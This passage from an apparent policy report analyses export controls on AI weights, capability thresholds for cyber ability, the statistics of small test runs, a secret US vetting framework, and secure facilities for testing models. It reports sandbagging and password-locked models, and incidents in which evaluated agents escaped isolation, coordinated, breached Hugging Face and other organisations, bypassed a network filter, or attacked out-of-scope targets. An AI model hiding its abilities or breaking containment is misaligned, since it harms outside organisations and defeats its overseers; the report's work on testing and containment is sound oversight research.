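The testers' results are also an argument against controlling weights at all. If a Chinese developer is likely to publish a comparable model within about half a year, a licence requirement delays a hostile state by about that long, while American companies have to do the paperwork for as long as the entry exists. Foreign customers may also leave. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries that depend on American models to keep published ones in case they lose access.

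BIS had already conceded part of this in January 2025, when it wrote that controls on general-purpose models behind the frontier would be ineffective. The entry exempted those models, so its purpose was to protect the lead of the best closed models over the best published ones.

A lead of a few months can mean a large gap in ability when models improve quickly. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on cyber by CAISI's measure, but in those four months Anthropic had produced Mythos Preview, which scored 57 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 21 per cent for GLM-5.2. UK AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing in 2023, and warns that its four-to-seven-month estimate does not predict how soon published models will match these two.

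UK AISI values the interval because it gives defenders time to prepare. Companies with access to the strongest closed models can use them to improve their defences before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. If someone steals the weights in the meantime, defenders lose that time.

None of this shows that export controls created the lead, since nobody enforced 4E091 and the developers kept their weights private anyway. A control on weights also cannot stop a foreign company from training an equally good model. It can only make the leading model's weights harder to obtain before then. On the 2026 evidence, that would have been of some use for Mythos Preview and very little for an eight-month-old general-purpose model. The objection is therefore strong against a list that keeps models for years, but weaker against one that drops them once a published model catches up. If the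 gap keeps narrowing, the second kind of list will have less and less to protect.

### Loosening the control by publishing

The entry treated published models the same regardless of who had published them or why. A Chinese company could therefore free American closed models from the licence requirement by publishing a strong model of its own, perhaps with its government's encouragement. But it would have to give its best work away, and if the exemption covered only American models that were no better than the published one, the company would gain no capability it did not already have.

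But the exemption compared operations, so it could also cover closed models that were better than the published one. With good private methods, the closed model in the worked example, trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, could be much better than a published model that sets the line at 1.5 × 10^26. The weights would go abroad only if the developer chose to send them, and the EAR's general prohibitions would still apply. However, the developer could store a copy in a foreign data centre without the security measures that BIS had attached to licence-free exports of controlled weights.

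A rival might also publish a model that looks better than it is. The difference between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's shows how inaccurate a line based on developers' own figures could be, although there is no sign that DeepSeek chose its benchmarks with American export law in mind. Averaging scores across fields creates a similar weakness, because a published model that excels at mathematics could raise the line for closed models whose danger lies in hacking.

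Officials could close most of these gaps by comparing models' abilities directly in each dangerous field, and by moving the line only after a government laboratory had tested the new model on private benchmarks. That would require steady testing, but CAISI's public reports have since stopped. Exporters would also have to wait for the results, which would have taken 31 days for GLM-5.2. A month of unnecessary licence applications would do much less harm than exempting the wrong model.

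## Classifying a model by what it can do

A capability threshold covers a model once it performs well enough on a stated test. Officials can set it directly on the dangerous ability and do not have to convert test scores into training operations, as 4E091's moving threshold required, but the classification can be no better than the test.

The United States adopted a threshold of this kind in 2026, outside export law. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence service, decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The government has not published the test or the qualifying score.

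### What the threshold has to specify

A threshold has to start from a specific harm, because "dangerous AI" is too vague to test for. A laboratory can test, for example, whether a model would let someone with little training break into a company's network. That test would miss a model that is poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens, so a government worried about both harms needs a threshold for each.

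Testers cannot let a model attack real companies, so they need a test that stands in for the harm. One example is UK AISI's simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. The pass mark sets how well the model has to do. For example, it might have to complete the attack in half its runs.

An elicitation standard sets how hard testers must try to bring out a model's abilities. It covers which tools they give the model, how much computing power they let it use, and whether they remove its safeguards or train it further. For a control on weights, the sensible benchmark is what someone who stole the weights could do, and a well-funded thief could do all of these things.

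The threshold also needs a rule for retesting. Developers keep training their models after the first test, and even unaltered weights can cross the threshold later if someone writes better software for running them. The rule might require a new test after any further training above a stated size, and every six months regardless.

### How little ten runs can settle

In UK AISI's tests on the 32-step network, models have finished the whole attack in 3 out of 10 runs and in 6 out of 10. With so few runs, luck could account for the difference.

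Each run is like a toss of a biased coin, and the testers want to estimate the bias, which is the model's true success rate. A 95 per cent confidence interval is the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For six successes in ten runs, the exact method sets the lower end at the rate where six or more successes would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, and the upper end at the rate where six or fewer would be equally rare.

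| Result | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| 10 of 10 | 69–100% |
| 15 of 50 | 18–45% |
| 30 of 50 | 45–74% |

The intervals for 3 and 6 out of 10 overlap across most of their length. Overlap does not by itself rule out a real difference, but a direct comparison also gives little evidence of one. If two equally good models completed nine attacks between them in ten runs each, the split would be at least as uneven as three and six about 37 per cent of the time.

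A standard formula gives the number of runs that could separate true rates of 30 and 60 per cent:

runs per model ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 39

The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that does. So about 40 runs of each model would usually be enough, and with 50 runs at the same success rates the two intervals no longer overlap. Smaller gaps require far more runs, and the testers would need about 385 of each model to tell a 50 per cent success rate from a 60 per cent one.

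Suppose the pass mark is five finished attacks in ten runs. A model with a true success rate of 40 per cent would reach it by luck 37 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 60 per cent would miss it 17 per cent of the time. With a pass mark of 20 in 40 runs, those error rates fall to about 13 and 7 per cent.

The rule also has to specify how to treat a model when the test results leave doubt about whether it meets the threshold. Suppose the government wants to control models that succeed at least half the time. A cautious rule would cover any model whose interval reaches 50 per cent, which after ten runs would include both of the models above. A lenient rule would cover only models whose whole interval lies above 50 per cent, so it would exempt both.

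Money is probably not the main obstacle to more runs, since 40 attempts at about £65 each would cost £2,600. Longer attempts cost more, and each attempt ties up machines that testers may need for other work. Testers could also learn more from each run by counting the steps completed, which distinguishes a model that stops at step 30 from one that stops at step 3. They should not treat the 32 steps as 32 separate trials, though, because a model that gets stuck early never reaches the later ones.

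After 400 runs on the same network, testers would know very precisely how the model performs on that network, but they still wouldn't know how it performs on others. A threshold for attacks on companies in general requires tests on several networks, built by different people and with different weaknesses.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that finishes the attack can do so under the conditions of the test, but one that fails may still have the ability. The testers may have given it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little computing power. A test result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do for users with more skill or resources.

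UK AISI made no special effort to improve the performance of the published models it tested. A foreign intelligence service with stolen weights would make that effort and could spend months on it.

Such an attacker can also try more than once. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time would have a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and a model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time would have a 65 per cent chance. Real attempts are less independent, since a failed attack may alert the defenders. But many attackers have more than one chance, and a pass mark of half the runs is suited to assessing the threat from those who have only one.

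For an export control, one well-documented success may therefore be enough to justify covering a model, but a few failures are a weak basis for clearing it. Ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 31 per cent. Testers would need 72 failures in a row to bring that limit down to 5 per cent by the same method, and the result would still hold only for the prompts and tools they had used.

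### Hidden ability, leaked questions and saturated tests

Weak elicitation is usually accidental, but a developer could also lower its model's score deliberately. To avoid a licence requirement, it could train the model to do badly on anything resembling a network attack unless the prompt contained a password. A model might also recognise a test and underperform without anyone intending it. In either case, repeating the test would only produce the same low score with a narrower confidence interval.

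To help detect abilities that a model did not show in testing, testers who hold the weights can train it briefly on correct solutions and test it again. A model that improves sharply after a few examples probably had the ability already, while one that lacks it should improve slowly. Testers can also look for mismatches, such as a model that writes excellent software but fails at simple hacking tasks. Testers who can only query the model on the developer's servers need the developer's cooperation to use the first method.

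Leaked questions distort the result in the opposite direction. If the solutions to a test were in the training data, the model can repeat them without being able to solve new problems, so its score is no longer a lower bound on its ability. Testers usually guard against this by keeping the questions private. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a testbed that evaluates models on data kept away from developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Private questions can still leak if a tester runs them on the developer's own machines, which exposes them to the developer.

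A test is saturated when the best models all score close to the maximum. The 32-step network will no longer separate the leading models once they finish every run. This harms a fixed pass mark less than a comparison between models, because a model that finishes every run has clearly passed. But the officials could not raise the mark, or tell a model slightly above it from one that could take over a well-defended bank. They would need a harder test before the old one saturated.

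### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Section 3 required the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cyber-defence agency, CISA) to set up a system for testing models within 60 days, by 1 August. They had to consult the White House, including the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST.

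The order calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess models' advanced cyber capabilities and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The NSA director makes this decision in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. The list omits the Department of Commerce, so its two bodies that deal with AI models, CAISI and BIS, have no guaranteed say in which models qualify. The order's phrase "such a determination" could mean either setting the threshold or applying it to a particular model. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, reads the order as giving the director both jobs.

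The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. Because that release is limited, the public may have to wait longer. The 30-day maximum is one day less than CAISI spent on GLM-5.2, and would leave little time for repeat runs or a serious attempt at elicitation.

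The final provision of Section 3 bars reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits to develop, publish, release or distribute new models. The bar applies only to that section and took no powers away from BIS under the Export Control Reform Act. Later in June, the Commerce Department used export law against two of Anthropic's models.

The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that models could escape the system if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

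### What emerged about the framework

The agencies met their deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day, as CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

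Over the following weeks, the White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, an opinion column in Semafor. The column also cites a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that the vetting would cover only top-tier models from American developers and leave out cheaper ones. In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its new Astra model for review and called the process "productive".

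The framework's text was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or disclose that one took place. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, had written to the White House asking it to publish the text. The framework seems to have remained undisclosed as of early December.

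| What a threshold needs | What the government has made public |
|---|---|
| A named harm | "Advanced cyber capabilities", without further detail |
| A test | That a classified benchmarking process exists |
| A pass mark | Nothing |
| An elicitation standard | Nothing |
| A rule for retesting | That agencies must "maintain" the process |

Outsiders have also lost the evidence they might have used to guess at the rest. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) cites reports that, within days of the June order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI still released results in July. By November it had stopped, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026), and two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

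A second executive order might have produced a public definition. In Order 14434 of 29 September, the president told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and gave his science adviser until 28 November to send him draft legislation defining the new term. The law firm Arnold & Porter's briefing *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order does not specify whether the draft will be public. No text appears to have come out by early December. A Bloomberg report of 29 November on the president's efforts to spread the term, carried by The Straits Times as *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), does not mention one.

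The term means the same as "artificial intelligence" in existing law. That definition is far too broad to help classify individual models. Only Congress can change it, and the president's draft will need votes from Democrats, who won 56 of the 100 Senate seats and a large majority in the House in the November elections, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

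### Whether the designation could serve export control

A covered frontier model is not a controlled item. The designation creates no licence requirement, lists no destinations, and does not distinguish between sending the model's weights abroad and answering queries from abroad. The order does not stop the developer of a covered model from copying its weights to a server in any country.

The Congressional Research Service nevertheless compares covered models with the dual-use goods in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries on which arms and technologies to control. The framework and the Arrangement have similar purposes. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) advised clients that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

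BIS could write a control-list entry for the closed weights of any model that the NSA director has designated. The authority would come from the 2018 statute, so section 3's bar on licensing would not prevent this. The entry would target an actual ability and would cover new models without a new rule. The secrecy of the pass mark would be only a limited problem, because the government could tell each developer whether its model was covered. However, developers could not classify their own models the way chip exporters classify their chips.

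A bigger difficulty is that testing is voluntary. Today a developer that submits a model gives up some time and confidentiality and may gain goodwill. If a designation also required a licence for every foreign server and every foreign employee with access to the weights, the companies most affected would have the strongest reason not to submit their models. Dangerous models might then go undesignated. An export rule would therefore need compulsory testing, at least for models above some level of training compute.

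The designation would also need a way to end. 4E091 exempted closed models once published ones had caught up, but the public information about the framework describes no way to remove a model from the category. The category also covers only cyber abilities, so biological dangers would need a separate entry.

These faults matter less when officials are deciding about one model than when they are writing a general rule. An NSA finding that a particular model can break into defended networks would be good grounds for a letter to its developer, provided the testers had recorded how they got the result. The framework as it stands would support decisions about individual models better than it would support a list.

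### Secret criteria and outside assessors

The practical case for a secret test is strong. Public questions end up in training data, and a benchmark built from the NSA's own knowledge of software flaws could teach attackers what to look for. A developer might also aim to score just below a published pass mark. The Semafor column adds that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the framework's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming. The government would want to keep discoveries about new ways to attack or defend networks private anyway.

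This last argument justifies keeping the findings secret better than it justifies keeping the criteria secret. It also assumes that the designation has few consequences. If the government only wants an early look at a model, a mistaken designation delays the developer by a few weeks. If the designation triggers a licence requirement, a mistake could cut the company off from foreign customers, and the company would need to know the reasons for the designation in order to respond.

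De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that the government should review powerful models before release and that some details should stay classified. She points out that export controls have long combined published thresholds with secret assessment methods. For example, governments published the encryption key lengths and computer performance levels at which a licence was needed, but not how they made their own assessments. For AI, she proposes a public screen based on compute or capability, followed by classified tests. A developer should be able to predict before training ends whether the government will want to review its model.

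Her comparison works less well for a pass mark than for a key length. Anyone can count the bits in a key, but a company can't interpret a mark of 60 per cent on a secret test. It would be more useful to publish a description of the ability, such as finishing an unaided attack on an undefended corporate network in most runs, together with the elicitation standard. Developers could then build their own version of the test. Some might use the description to train a model to fail, but any developer that knows the framework covers hacking can already try that.

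De Mooy also wants developers to receive written reasons and a right of appeal. She illustrates the problems of having no published rules with events from the weeks before the framework was finished. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks, and nobody outside could tell when the government's 30 days had begun or what would happen when they ended. About 100 organisations had access under the new arrangements, with no published criteria for choosing them.

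The Federation of American Scientists focuses on who checks the NSA. If the same director sets the standard and decides which models meet it, no one else with the right expertise can catch an error. The NSA might, for example, base a pass mark on ten runs or mistake a badly prompted model for a weak one, and outsiders would not see the mistake.

The federation proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are private or university-run institutions that work mainly for the government. The proposal names MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.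 Federal agencies would keep the final decision, as they do in the government's programme for approving cloud services. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners.

The centres would be well placed to find technical mistakes. They could repeat the runs, try other prompts and report how far the results agreed. They would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers, because the NSA is part of the department that pays for much of their work. A centre might hesitate to tell an important sponsor that its threshold was wrong. It would help if the centre also sent its reports to an inspector general or to the congressional intelligence committees. The federation accepts that another assessor would take time and money, but considers both manageable. Finding the time may be harder than finding the money if the whole review has to fit into 30 days.

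In the voluntary accord they signed with the White House in September, six technology companies also agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026). The auditors will work for the companies and monitor the safety of the companies' models, so they have no role in checking the NSA's threshold.

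## Secure facilities for testing models

A developer doesn't want to hand over its model's weights for a test, and the government doesn't want the developer to see its questions, so a test facility has to protect the weights from theft and the questions from disclosure. If the test involves hacking, the model may also attack computers outside the test, so the facility has to protect those too.

Testers learn most when they can freely run the model, retrain it and examine its internals, but every person and machine with that access is another way the weights could leak. Testers can query the model through the developer's interface, work at the developer's offices, use a shared computer that neither side can fully read, or move the weights into a classified government building.

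### Leaving the weights with the developer

In the simplest arrangement, testers send their questions to the developer's servers over an API, as a customer would. The weights stay behind the developer's defences, so the test adds almost no risk of theft.

The questions are much less safe because the developer's servers receive them in plain text, as Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals*. The developer can promise not to log them, but the testers have to trust that promise, and questions can end up in training data by accident. The paper cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. If a test is classified, sending the questions to staff without clearances would itself disclose them.

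Testers also can't be sure which model is answering. The developer could direct their queries to a weaker model, or give them the wrong version by mistake. This is a serious weakness for classification, because a ruling has to apply to a particular weights file.

Besides allowing ordinary queries, a developer can give testers access to a version of the model without safeguards or let them fine-tune the model remotely, although the developer then sees their training examples. But testers cannot examine the calculations inside the model unless the developer builds them a tool for it.

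At the developer's offices, testers can use the developer's own machines to fine-tune the model and inspect its internals, which may help them find abilities it did not show in its answers. Outsiders seldom get this access. According to Trask and colleagues, it tends to go to evaluators with close ties to the developer, such as its own employees.

The questions still have to pass through the developer's machines, and the visit also exposes the developer's own secrets to the testers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some design methods. A developer will not want the same testers to visit its main competitor a month later.

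### A computer that neither side can read

An enclave is a protected mode of a computer chip. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the owner of the machine cannot read it. The chip creates the encryption key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. The chip can also use secret numbers from the factory to sign a statement of exactly what software it is running.

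Trask and colleagues use these features to test a model. One party rents a machine and starts the enclave. Both parties get the chip's signed statement and compare it with software that anyone can rebuild from public source code. If the two match, the developer sends in its weights and the testers send in their questions, each over an encrypted connection. Nothing runs until both have approved the code. The enclave then runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down. The party that rented the machine has no special control over it except the ability to switch it off.

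If parts of the code are trade secrets, their owner can hide them. The software checks that the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

OpenMined, the non-profit that develops the software, first tried the method in 2024 with UK AISI and Anthropic. That trial used only public material, including the old model GPT-2 (OpenMined, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*). *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced the first test in which both sides used confidential material. An American research institute and the Singapore AI Safety Institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on unpublished questions. The testers could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions.

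Testing a model in a secure enclave could be useful under an export control, because a foreign institute can examine the model without receiving a readable copy. If the enclave is in the United States, the weights don't have to leave the country.

The method still depends on trust in the chip's manufacturer, which vouches for each chip. The testers have to assume that the manufacturer will not collude with the cloud provider. In the pilot, the provider was Google, which also owned the model. A government that wanted to classify Google's models this way should rent machines from another company. If it used its own machines instead, Google would have to trust that officials could not pressure an American chip company into helping the government.

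Model size is another limit. The pilot used machines with a single Nvidia H100 chip, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model the size of Kimi K3, at 2.8 terabytes, would need at least 35 such chips working together inside enclaves. Trask and colleagues put the loss of computing speed from encryption at under 5 per cent, so the encryption itself should not be much of an obstacle.

In principle, an enclave can run any test that both sides approve, including fine-tuning and measurements of the model's internals. Exploratory work would be slow, because a tester who wants to follow up on an odd answer has to write new code and wait for the developer to approve it.

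*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building similar guarantees into AI hardware. Testers could then confirm that they had the right model, and a developer could prove that it had run certain tests at regular intervals during training. These regular tests would help officials catch a model that crosses a capability threshold between formal tests.

### Weights in a government building

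The developer could instead deliver the weights to a classified site, for example on an encrypted drive, and let the government run them on its own machines. The developer would never see the test questions. The testers could remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model, inspect every layer and change their plans without asking the developer.

CAISI already has this freedom with published models such as GLM-5.2. With a closed model, the same freedom would require a second copy of the weights outside the developer's control. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside tester received a readable copy of a leading model's weights so that it could keep its test questions secret.

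| Arrangement | Risk to weights | Risk to questions | Who keeps the model isolated | Tests it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's interface | Very low | High | Developer and testers, each at their own end | Queries; no safeguards and some fine-tuning if the developer agrees |
| Developer's offices | Low | High | Developer | Fine-tuning and inspection of internals, under supervision |
| Shared enclave | Low if the chips and software are sound | Low if the chips and software are sound | Whoever sets up the enclave, with software both sides have checked | Anything both sides approve that fits on the machines |
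| Government site | Depends on the site | Very low | Government | Anything |

Most models would not need to go to the government site. A model that reaches the threshold when tested through the developer's interface needs no deeper test. Deeper access matters more when a model does not reach the threshold and officials suspect that the test missed something.

### What governments have now

The American arrangements are voluntary. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, which CAISI has since renegotiated, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none.

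The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, but NIST did not name a site or say whether any developer had sent its weights to one. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. When the taskforce began in November 2024, its members included the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of the department's national laboratories.

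Those laboratories are obvious candidates for a classified site. Some of them design nuclear weapons, so they have guarded buildings, cleared scientists and very large computers on closed networks. Anthropic has said that the department's National Nuclear Security Administration began assessing the company's models for nuclear risks in 2024. One of the weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, has also helped to build Mjölnir, a testbed that checks whether uploaded AI models are vulnerable to attack rather than whether they are dangerous themselves. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* says it is meant to help utilities and other energy companies find out how easily an attacker could manipulate a model or extract information from it.

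The government is also trying to keep more of its test questions private. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company had held the data back so that models could not have seen it before. Testing a closed model through an interface would expose such questions the first time they were used. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined to look for ways to avoid this. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives national security as one reason a test might have to stay confidential.

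UK AISI likewise depends on what developers agree to. It has worked with CAISI to find security flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, which led both companies to make improvements. The way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which cyber tests the two institutes could run. Britain could ask American developers to send their weights to a secure site in London, but the transfer would be an export under a control like 4E091. Testing the models through interfaces or in enclaves on American soil avoids this problem.

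### When models under test reached outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts published models. METR, an independent testing group, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

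The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. One of the models had released harmful software that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

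OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, this time during training, when an agent got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The company stopped the run and then paused all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

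In all these cases the machines must have had some route to the internet, and the operators relied on settings or filters to block it. A government site could remove the route. If no cable or wireless link leaves the building, a wrong setting cannot let a model attack a company outside. But realistic cyber tests need software, websites and services for the model to work with, so staff have to copy these in or build imitations.

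UK AISI's work on OpenAI's Astra model suggests that the effort is worthwhile. The institute tested a pre-release version with its cyber safeguards off, entirely in simulation. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the model attacked targets outside the scope of its task without being asked in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, ten runs would very probably include at least one such attack. If the tests had run on a connected network, the institute would have had to rely on its filters to stop every attack.

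### RAND's five security levels

A disconnected network also makes the weights harder to steal, but thieves can still, for example, bribe an employee or tamper with equipment before it arrives. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) identified 38 methods of attack in nine categories. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and used their views to define five security levels based on which attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

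| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage, interfaces that make copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
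| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on data leaving, enclaves, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

The top two levels differ mainly in how much effort the attacker makes. SL4 is meant to protect against operations that a leading state can carry out more than 100 times a year, and SL5 against the handful that it cares about most. An operation against a building that held the best models of several American companies would surely be among that handful, so the building would need SL5.

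RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Part of the problem was that developers have to keep their models online for customers, and RAND did not think anyone could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A test site has no customers, so it could keep the weights on an isolated network all the time. It would still have to find trustworthy hardware suppliers, watch its own staff and search its systems for flaws that nobody else had discovered.

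Classified status alone would not be enough. Protection equivalent to that for top-secret material is only one item on RAND's list for SL5. RAND also names American intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

The experts disagreed most about these higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which appeared in a first revision in May 2026, sets out requirements for AI data centres. A proposal from IFP, an American think tank, calls for a national sprint to reach SL5. Neither document is evidence that a working SL5 site exists.

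Until one does, an SL4 site could reasonably hold one company's weights for a few weeks, if the test is important and the developer's security is no better. It should not hold several companies' weights at once.

### Running the site

Holding a model the size of Kimi K3 takes 35 H100 chips, and running it takes more because it also needs working memory. A common method of full fine-tuning stores about 16 bytes for each weight, or 45 terabytes in all, which would fill 560 chips. Methods that train only a small addition to the model need far fewer chips, but they may not draw out as much of the model's ability.

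A disconnected site cannot rent extra chips from a public cloud when it is busy, so it has to install enough for its largest test. Many of those chips are idle the rest of the time. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes as assessors would also need the chips, power and cooling to run the largest models.

Test results have to leave the site, but a slow outgoing connection makes the weights much harder to steal. At 10 gigabits a second, a fast data-centre connection, 2.8 terabytes of weights could leave in 37 minutes, compared with 259 days at one megabit a second. The written records of 1,000 test runs, at 100,000 tokens each and about four bytes a token, would take less than an hour at the slower speed. Some of RAND's experts thought that such limits would interfere too much with legitimate use, but this matters less for a site that only sends out test results.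 At SL5, staff would have to review the results and carry them out by hand.

Limiting the number of people with access to a model's weights is harder than limiting cable connections. Some of RAND's experts wanted to reduce that number to the low tens, though others thought this unnecessary or impractical. A test site could meet such a limit more easily than a developer with hundreds of researchers. The site would also need a separate team for each company, at least for tests that reveal a model's design. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a regulator that would approve advanced models before release, lists the regulator's own information and personnel security among the prerequisites for starting the system.

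The site has to log who enters, who opens the weight files and how much data moves. The developer will want to see those records, since they are its main evidence that nobody copied the weights. But a full record of a test would also reveal the test questions. The site could keep one log of access to the weights for the developer and a separate log of the questions and answers for the government.

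After the test, the site has to delete the weights. Overwriting terabytes on many drives is slow and easy to get wrong. Encrypting the weights on arrival and destroying the key afterwards is simpler, and an enclave does this automatically. Backups and fine-tuned versions need the same treatment, because a fine-tuned version contains most of what a thief would want from the original.

Officials can keep a cryptographic hash of the model file, rather than the file itself, in case the developer disputes the model's classification. A hash is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if even one weight changes. If the developer brings the model back later, officials can use the hash to check that it is the one they tested. The developer cannot prove that the site kept no copy, so it has to rely on the access log and the limits on data leaving the building.

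### The danger of a single target

The most serious objection to a government site is that it would put several companies' best models in one building, where a single break-in could expose them all. RAND's analysis supports part of this objection, because a second, less secure copy gives thieves a way to get the weights however well the developer guards the original.

Storing a second copy of a model's weights at a government site adds some risk, even if the site is more secure than the developer. Suppose, using invented figures, that a thief has a 5 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from any given developer and a 1 per cent chance of breaking into the government site. If the thefts are independent, a model stored in both places has a 5.95 per cent chance of being stolen each year, which is a small increase for any one company. But if the site stores the weights of five companies,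 the chance of losing all five in a year rises from about one in three million to about one in a hundred.

This argument is strong against a permanent store of weights but weaker against a site that tests one model at a time and then deletes it. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, keeping a model for 30 days adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of theft, and a break-in exposes only one company's model. But an intruder who was already inside could copy each model as it arrived, so the site would have to wipe and recheck its machines between tests or use separate machines for each company.

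If each model takes 30 days, such a site could test about twelve a year. CAISI has been testing far more than that, but twelve may be enough if officials send only the models they cannot decide on using other tests.

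## What developers must report

Officials have to know that a model exists before they can send it to a secure site. A developer can train a model for months without announcing it, and outsiders can't see how much computing the training used or which servers hold the weights. A government that wants these facts has to get them from the developer.

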